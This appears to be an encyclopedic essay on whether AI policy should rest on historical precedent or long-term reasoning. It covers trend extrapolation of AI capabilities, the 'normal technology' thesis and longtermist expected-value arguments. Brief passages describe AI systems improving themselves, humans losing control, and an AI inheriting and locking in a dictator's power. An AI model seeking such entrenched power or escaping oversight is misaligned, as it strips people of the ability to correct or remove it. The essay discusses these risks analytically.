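# Historical Precedent and Long-Term Reasoning in Decisions about Transformative AI

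## What past experience and long-term reasoning each offer a decision-maker

People who make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two main sources of guidance. They can study how earlier technologies turned out (precedent-based reasoning), or use arguments and models to work out what a choice might do over centuries or longer, where no past case exists (long-horizon reasoning). The two often lead to different advice, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much weight each deserves.

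A government deciding how to handle the next generation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, can let development proceed under ordinary law and deal with harms as they appear. It can restrict development strongly, for instance by banning companies from training or releasing models above a certain level of capability. Or it can prepare now by hiring evaluators, securing legal powers and making a trigger commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that one such sign could be AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

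Legislators already face versions of this choice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials require developers to limit how fast their models gain capability, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has sections on a power to stop and on safeguards for irreversible release. The committee concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

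### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out the idea. Its examples include AI that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to human wages, and AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms civilisation. Because the definition is based on effects on the world, a system with narrow abilities could meet it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually means human-level performance across a wide range of tasks.

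Many people use "transformative" far more loosely. Business consultants apply it to changes in how firms work, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such changes fall far short of an industrial revolution. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. The difference matters to the government in the example because a forecast that AI will reorganise offices gives it little reason to impose strong restrictions on development, while a forecast of a second industrial revolution might justify them.

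Suppose a transport ministry is planning a railway line and wants to use past projects to predict whether it will open late. The country's existing comparable lines form a reference class, and if seven in ten of them opened late, the base rate of delay is 70 percent. A forecaster who starts from that figure takes the outside view, while one who starts from the new line's own geology, contracts and timetable takes the inside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners who take the inside view tend to underestimate costs and completion times, which is a good reason to start with the outside view. But the line belongs to many reference classes at once (all railways, railways with tunnels, all public works in that region), the rate of delay differs among them, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one.

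Long-horizon reasoning usually relies on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A measure with a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, which is higher than that of a measure certain to save 80. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of people's main moral priorities today. A longtermist choosing between funding a malaria programme and funding research that might lower the chance of human extinction would count everyone who might live in later centuries as a potential beneficiary of the research.

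The sum can then favour the research even if the research will very probably achieve nothing. The sum also becomes very sensitive to guesses. If a trillion future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth a million lives in expectation and a one-in-a-billion chance is worth a thousand, but nobody has observations that could distinguish those probabilities. Whether future people should count as much as present ones is a separate moral question that better forecasting would not settle.

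### Three uses of the past

An appeal to history can mean a base rate, a trend or an analogy, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

Karnofsky observes that the world has seen two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as impossible. Counting these events gives a base rate for any twenty-year period of 0.4 percent over the full 10,000 years, or nearly 7 percent over the last 300. Karnofsky's own estimate in 2016 was at least 10 percent within twenty years. It rested mostly on the inside view, formed through long discussions with a few AI researchers about the remaining technical obstacles.

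A decision-maker can also count the past catastrophes that societies survived. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed each into new norms and institutions. The list is short, and Makrehchi chose it by hand. Two of its entries, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, were not technologies, and both show that a society can "absorb" an event that kills a very large part of its population. Such a list also cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would have been left to compile it.

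Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. The best-known series for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a horizon H doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) applies this method to 2026. In January the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. By early March a newer model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95 percent confidence interval was 5.3 to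 66 hours.

Over a five-year parliament, small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the time horizon. Doubling every seven months, the pace Sarma and colleagues give for 2019 to 2025, multiplies the horizon by about 380, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

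The implications of METR's series for ordinary work are much less settled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where success takes judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a similar caution because the three measures that sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's series with company data on real research work. At an 80 percent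 success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

An analogy doesn't require many cases or a trend. It can rest on a single past case, provided that whatever produced the outcome then is also at work in the new case. Economists reason this way from the decades that factories took to gain from electrification. Makrehchi compares AI with mass production. Factory owners spread the cost of machinery over huge volumes of output, which lowered unit costs. AI developers likewise pay heavily for training and very little for each additional translation or draft. The same mechanism seems to apply, so it is reasonable to infer that prices for routine mental work will fall.

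Makrehchi's comparison of AI with nuclear technology holds less well for control. Both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, and both could do irreversible damage. But nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases them, as Makrehchi acknowledges. Arms control worked on warheads because of these physical requirements, so a government can't infer from that success that it will work on AI. The analogy may still hold for the computing power needed to train models, which Makrehchi proposes that governments track.

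These uses of the past would lead the government towards different decisions. A minister who counts catastrophes finds few technologies that ruined a civilisation and leans towards letting AI proceed. A minister who extends METR's curve expects enormous growth in capability before the next election and doubts that regulators can adapt as quickly as they did before. Both are reasoning from precedent, and their views do not strictly contradict each other, because the count concerns what happened to societies while the curve concerns what machines do in tests. Connecting the two requires an account of how capability produces social effects, which neither the count nor the curve provides.

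### Where each kind of reasoning gives out

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that no number of past cases proves that the next one will resemble them. Arguing that nature will stay regular because it always has been assumes the point at issue. This problem of induction applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to AI, so it gives a government no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Precedent becomes a weaker guide the more a case differs from past ones, because a feature that no past case had cannot have influenced the recorded outcomes. For AI, the most disputed such feature is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. Machine tools were used to make better machine tools, but engineers designed them. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer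 Anthropic.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for a discontinuity, a break after which the old regularities no longer hold. The tests are whether simple scaling models still predict performance; whether systems improve their own training without human oversight; whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data still limit growth; and whether labour markets, schools and courts adapt within years or change overwhelms them within months. These are sensible things to watch, but most would reveal a break only once it was under way, so a government that plans to rely on them needs its powers in place beforehand.

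Long-horizon arguments can take novelty into account because they do not depend on a past case, but their most distant predictions get the least correction. A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. Cotra could see by March that a forecast for December was probably too low. AGI forecasters have no resolved cases, as Sarma and colleagues note in their review (language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it), and a good record on short, well-defined questions may not transfer. Neither a person who predicts how a law of 2027 will affect the year 2500 nor the government that acts on the prediction will ever find out whether it was right.

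### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's Department of Government, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of this debate depends on beliefs about history that usually go undefended. They read prominent writers on AI's future and asked what each must assume to predict whether AGI will transform society. Because they set aside whether the result would be good or bad, they place Sam Altman of OpenAI, an enthusiast, in the same camp as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of catastrophe.

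Strong "transformationalists" hold that radical change is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said so in 1983, and a decade later he said it would come from constant acceleration in technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and competitors who will stop at nothing to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but holds that each successor starts a steeper curve, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Weak transformationalists claim only that radical change is likely. Bostrom made this claim conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible.

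"Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics also want to forecast from long historical curves but disagree about which curve to use. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that everything under competitive pressure meets limits and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics reject such forecasting because they believe that nobody can meaningfully predict technology over the long term, or that shorter-term questions deserve priority. Fisher and Severini count among them the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited an analysis of AI's impact to ten years.

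Kurzweil and Modis could argue for years over the same record because early data fit both an exponential and an S-curve. An S-curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint m has the formula L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is very nearly L × e^(k(t − m)), an exponential. Kurzweil replied to Modis that they simply disagreed about how long the levelling off would take. Skeptics can also put the ceiling in the wrong place. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, but the American figure has since passed 90.

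Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise it? How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology? Will innovation outpace, keep pace with or fall behind the bottlenecks it meets? In their view, science cannot prove an answer to any of these.

Their classification does not match the division between precedent and long-term reasoning. Kurzweil, the most confident of the transformationalists, appeals to more history than anyone else, going back to the Big Bang. Acemoglu also works from past data but refuses to project them far. The two disagree about which use of the past to trust and how far to extrapolate from it.

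Fisher and Severini's evidence for these claims is a close reading of texts they selected. It shows convincingly that writers who assert inevitability in print rely on a premise they have not defended. It cannot show how many researchers hold each view, or that someone's picture of history produced their forecast rather than the reverse. For example, Fisher and Severini suggest that the expert surveys Bostrom cites probably reflect the influence of Vinge and Kurzweil's movement. They note that one survey had a response rate of 31 percent and that about 68 percent of its respondents came from conferences run by the survey's makers. Those are good reasons to distrust the sample, but they don't establish why the respondents answered as they did, which would require asking them.

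Fisher and Severini's larger conclusion, that the debate does not come down to empirical questions, seems partly right. Whether a machine can have "genuine" intelligence may well remain a dispute about words, and a government can regulate a system that does a scientist's work without settling it. But economists do measure the contest between innovation and bottlenecks, and Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Sarma and colleagues accept that the field may lack shared standards of evidence, but they still tie much of the disagreement to observable things, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and what share of AI research the systems carry out. A government could write signs like these into a trigger commitment, though it would still have to decide, without a measurement, how much the distant future should count.

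## The case for relying on precedent

Planners who take the inside view tend to underestimate time and cost, and defenders of precedent suspect that forecasts of rapid change from AI have the same weakness. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this position furthest, and they also try to explain why powerful technologies have changed economies slowly.

### Why forecasters trust the outside view

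*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a team Kahneman joined in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. About a year into the work, the members each estimated how much longer it would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate similar to everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

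One anecdote proves little, but the reason behind it applies to planning in general. A planner pictures the steps that lead to completion, and each possible setback looks unlikely by itself. If a project can go wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The outcomes of past projects already reflect setbacks, including those that nobody thought of.

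*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, found the same bias in a comparison of the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. If the planners had just been guessing badly, overestimates would have offset some of the underestimates, and the planners would probably have improved with practice. But their estimates did not improve over 70 years.

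Flyvbjerg proposes correcting each new estimate by the overruns in a reference class of finished projects. Britain's Department for Transport adopted this method in 2004. A planner who wanted an 80 percent chance of keeping a railway within budget would add 57 percent to the engineers' estimate.

Flyvbjerg also suspects that many planners deliberately lower their estimates to win approval. AI companies have a comparable incentive to predict rapid transformation, because such predictions attract investors. Governments therefore have some reason to discount these predictions, though companies with this incentive can still be right. The evidence on planning concerns how long people take to carry out their own projects, so it is more useful for judging a hospital's plan to reorganise around AI than for predicting how quickly a model's test scores will rise.

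Nobody can apply Flyvbjerg's method directly to AI as a whole. There have been too few "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions as far-reaching as electricity or the computer, to give a meaningful average.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor address the shortage of cases by arguing from a mechanism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform society as those did, but over decades, and they think people and institutions can stay in control of how they use it.

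"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI comes to affect the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. AI has its full effect on output and employment only after all four stages, and each stage has its own limit on speed.

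Invention is moving quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor mention some obstacles, such as the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, as when they neglected neural networks for decades. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The harm that mistakes can cause often limits innovation. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, because a lost practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers had to keep the cars safe throughout. In other fields, the obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down, which an AI product may have to acquire sector by sector or even firm by firm.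 Test scores do not reflect these difficulties. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve easily, and few of the skills that lawyers use with clients.

Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, on any given day almost a year after ChatGPT introduced them. Those figures are now old, and the second partly undermines the argument, because use of the thinking models jumped once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch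 to them automatically, without users having to change their habits.

Diffusion is slowest where errors can hurt people. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues once listed about 50 systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, for example whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on the treatment for sepsis. Regulators ask for evidence to catch such faults, and collecting it takes time.

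### Forty years of factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to be placed along the shafts, and owners often built upwards to keep the shafts short. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which brought them only modest savings.

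The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then spread over a single storey, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them, and workers could repair one machine without stopping a whole row. But to get these benefits, owners had to abandon buildings that still worked, and nobody knew the best layout until many firms had experimented. The new layouts also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train people differently. Electric motors did not drive more than half of factory machinery until the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's first power stations. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the same decade, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of the motors.

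David used the history of the dynamo to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, and that history implied that the gains would come once firms reorganised. American productivity grew about twice as fast in the decade after 1995 as in the two decades before, and economists credit information technology with much of the rise. David's explanation therefore passed a test whose outcome was unknown when he wrote. The test was loose, though, because David did not specify when the surge would start, and it faded after about ten years.

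The argument applies the same mechanism to AI. A new capability adds little until people rearrange their work around it, and they have to find the right arrangement by trial and error. How fast they find it depends on how quickly buildings, contracts, training and law can change. Better motors did not speed up those changes, and better AI models may not either. To refute this argument, a critic would have to show that AI removes the need to reorganise or makes reorganising much faster, not just that AI is more impressive than electricity.

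Either could happen. Software needs no new building, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the guide that companies now deliver new capabilities to users instantly, although they think this has sped up diffusion only slightly. A firm designed around AI from the start has no old layout to abandon. An AI that could redesign a company's work might also shorten the trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns will apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", so how far they rely on precedent depends on what they would accept as such evidence.

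The mechanism also has little bearing on deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but not that its risks were normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they had always argued these two points separately. A criminal who uses AI for a cyberattack does not have to wait for organisations to reorganise, so Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do and on how well society prepares. Their argument from electrification is therefore no reason for a minister to feel reassured about cyberattacks or engineered pathogens.

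### Narayanan's 2026 keynote

Narayanan restated the theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9, 2026. He said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects look very different from past ones. He now calls the last and slowest stage "adaptation" and believes it has not really started, even in software engineering.

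Narayanan's main new evidence was about the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test may succeed every time on 70 percent of the tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, in which case somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

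His team at Princeton therefore measured 10 to 12 other properties, in four groups: whether an agent performs consistently, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether its failures are recoverable. They used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose a lot in that time, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

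This would explain why a company might hesitate to automate a process with an agent that does very well in demonstrations, but it doesn't show that reliability will always lag. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what people do at work, and another team might combine the measures differently. Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving, and if it caught up within a few years, firms would lose one of their main reasons to wait.

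Narayanan also thinks companies can achieve at least some form of recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. The term could mean a model that proposes thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, which he compares to automated tuning methods researchers have used for years. It could also mean a system that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide. He thinks even the stronger version would not automatically produce superintelligence or transform the economy, because many bottlenecks lie outside the computer. A self-improving system might design new medicines very quickly, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

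The argument is strong for medicine and weaker for work done entirely on computers, including much of AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate that research from end to end, and says in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that this would make the future almost impossible to forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that such automation might increase the risk of humans losing control. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues, closer to Narayanan's view, that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a sudden takeoff.

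Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues have tested how close agents are to doing such research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Each agent had six days and, according to R&D World, $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

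Graders who have spent months on a problem can judge an answer better than a hurried reviewer, though they may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. AI can also matter without working alone. METR found that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that it can speed up research considerably while people still choose the questions.

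### Capability and economic effect in 2026

The clearest support for the theory in 2026 came from software, where people adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

Narayanan offers an explanation in his keynote. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of engineers' work before AI sped it up. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and maintaining the code. Under Amdahl's law, if coding is a share p of the work and AI makes it s times faster, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). With p = 1/3 and s = 2.8 (an increase of 180 percent), output rises by about 27 percent. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 50 percent.

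The close match with the measured 30 percent is partly luck, because 180 percent was the top of the range and coding activity is not the same as speed. But the calculation shows how a large gain in one part of a job can become a small gain overall. It also shows that if AI sped up deciding and testing as much as it has sped up coding, releases would increase just as fast.

Figures for the wider economy also looked ordinary in the spring. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's evidence, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan's favourite example is radiology, where employment has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would be basically extinct within five years. The evidence on translators is less clear.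 In the keynote Narayanan called their employment more or less stable, but the 2025 essay had listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Ordinary economic figures are consistent with both slow diffusion and the period just before a rapid change.

The keynote's claims have held up much less well in mathematics. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great leaps of human creativity, such as finding a surprising connection between unrelated fields. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains and called his explanations hypotheses. Twelve days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939.

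Far more results followed in the autumn. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes "clever new ideas" in 372 of them. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, a conjecture that had served since the late 1970s as a warm-up for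 P versus NP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

Narayanan's claim now looks much weaker than it did in July. He can still point out that people had already posed these problems, and that mathematics is one of the verifiable tasks where he expected AI to keep improving, because a computer can check a proof. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar distinction in the summer, when The Algorithmic Bridge quoted him as saying that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Anyone who had planned around "nowhere close" would have been badly surprised by November.

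The same proofs fit Narayanan and Kapoor's economic theory quite well, since it predicts great progress in methods with little immediate use. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

Narayanan does not seem to have replied publicly to the autumn proofs, but the 2025 guide had already argued that a breakthrough should not cast doubt on the theory, because the theory predicts slow effects even from rapidly improving AI. This is a fair defence of the economic argument, but it does not support the claim about creativity, which was about what AI can do.

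### The exception and the tests

Critics can fairly object that "unless and until" leaves out the case in dispute. Few people would deny that AI will spread slowly if it behaves like electricity, but those who want strong restrictions worry that it won't behave that way. A theory that holds only until a discontinuity arrives doesn't help a government judge how likely one is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because something quite new could also spread gradually.

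Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that their thesis seems almost tautological to many readers, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, yet they maintain that the theory would still hold in that case because the bottlenecks are external. It is therefore unclear whether they think self-improvement alone would make the theory wrong, or only self-improvement followed by sudden economic change. If they mean the second, they have conceded only that the theory would be wrong if its predictions failed, which is true of any theory.

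They reply that they have made predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They prefer these to probabilities of catastrophe, which they consider baseless. In the 2025 essay they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. The forecasting site Metaculus already runs contests between bots and professional forecasters, and the best bots statistically tied with the professionals in summer 2026. The essay makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. To test it, researchers would have to ask participants to give up something that matters to them. One earlier study asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

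Both predictions could be proved wrong, but they concern the limits of AI's abilities. A machine that forecast elections better than any team would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, yet hospitals and factories might still take decades to reorganise. The economic prediction is more central to the theory, but its timescale makes it hard to refute, since it fits both ten uneventful years and a fairly fast start followed by a long delay.

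Narayanan and Kapoor do name one measure that would change sooner, the rate at which people adopt AI for consequential tasks. They called it a key metric to track, and wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption in such tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields.

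A government could sharpen the test by setting thresholds in advance for what would count as evidence that the usual limits were failing. It might choose, for example, software releases rising as fast as coding activity for a year, or hospitals letting AI prescribe without review across several specialties. This also guards against a habit that Aaronson criticises in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), where sceptics say of each new achievement that they never doubted it and that only the next one will matter.

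## The case for reasoning from the long term

A government that waits for measured evidence assumes that it will still be able to act when the evidence appears. Defenders of long-horizon reasoning think that AI could make this assumption false, and that the resulting mistake could last as long as civilisation does. They combine a philosophical argument, that effects on the distant future outweigh everything else in some decisions, with a forecast that people will soon face such decisions because of AI. One can accept the argument or the forecast without accepting the other.

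### The argument for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the distant future is one key priority among others. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, go further and argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now. They make this claim about a few decisions they consider most important, including how a society spends unrestricted money and which career a graduate chooses.

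"The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from the number of people who may live in the future. It estimates this number partly by taking the outside view, with other mammal species as the reference class. Mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, which suggests at least a million years for humanity. At 10 billion lives per century, that makes 10^14 future people, or more than 10,000 for each person alive now. The comparison could mislead in either direction, because only humans have vaccines, which could help them last longer, and nuclear weapons, which could end them sooner. The estimate rises to about 10^27 if people settle the solar system, and to 10^45 if conscious digital beings fill the Milky Way.

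The expected number of future people depends mostly on the largest future that a person takes seriously. A 50 percent chance of no future people only halves the number, while a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the 10^14 figure by 100. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, but they also test the argument on 10^18 and 10^14, the last of which excludes space settlement and digital minds. A reader who finds galactic settlement absurd can therefore judge the argument on the smallest figure.

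Greaves and MacAskill also have to show that people can predictably affect this future. The effects of most choices may fade, an objection that the philosopher David Thorstad has pressed, so they look for "persistent states", conditions that are likely to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world might soon enter either of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then changing the odds between them has a lasting effect.

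Human extinction is the obvious example, and lock-in through AI is another. A dictator with an AI police force and army could prevent rebellions and coups, then hand power to an AI system that has the same goals, does not age and can copy itself. The lock-in example also makes the argument less dependent on a disputed view about extinction. Many people think nobody is worse off if future generations never exist, but under lock-in a large population exists either way, and the difference is in how well people live.

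If the expected number of future people is N, a choice that lowers the chance of losing their future by Δ has an expected gain of N × Δ lives. With N = 10^14, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) has an expected gain of a million lives.

This sum depends on values as well as facts, because it gives a life in the year 3000 the same weight as a life today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years away would count for about one 21,000th of a present one, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would then fail. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are divided. In one survey, only 38 percent of specialists favoured a rate of zero.

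The sum also combines very small expected benefits to a very large number of people. Heikkiken argues that strong longtermism is less robust than Greaves and MacAskill suggest, because some moral views do not allow this kind of addition. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would also rule out a duty to fight in the Second World War, because each Briton who enlisted made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet it seems clear that some of them had such a duty. They hold more generally that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies.

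### What $100 might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill compare the best way to spend money on the near future with several ways to spend it on the far future. Charities that hand out insecticide-treated bednets save about one life per $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. The evidence for this is solid, so the benefit is about as close to certain as a donor can get.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion (10^−12). Multiplied by 10^14 future people, this comes to 100 lives per $100, or 4,000 times as many as the bednets save.

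| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate of how many people will live in the future, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bednets, and it has the weakest evidence of the four options. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves, so they rely on expert surveys and their own judgment.

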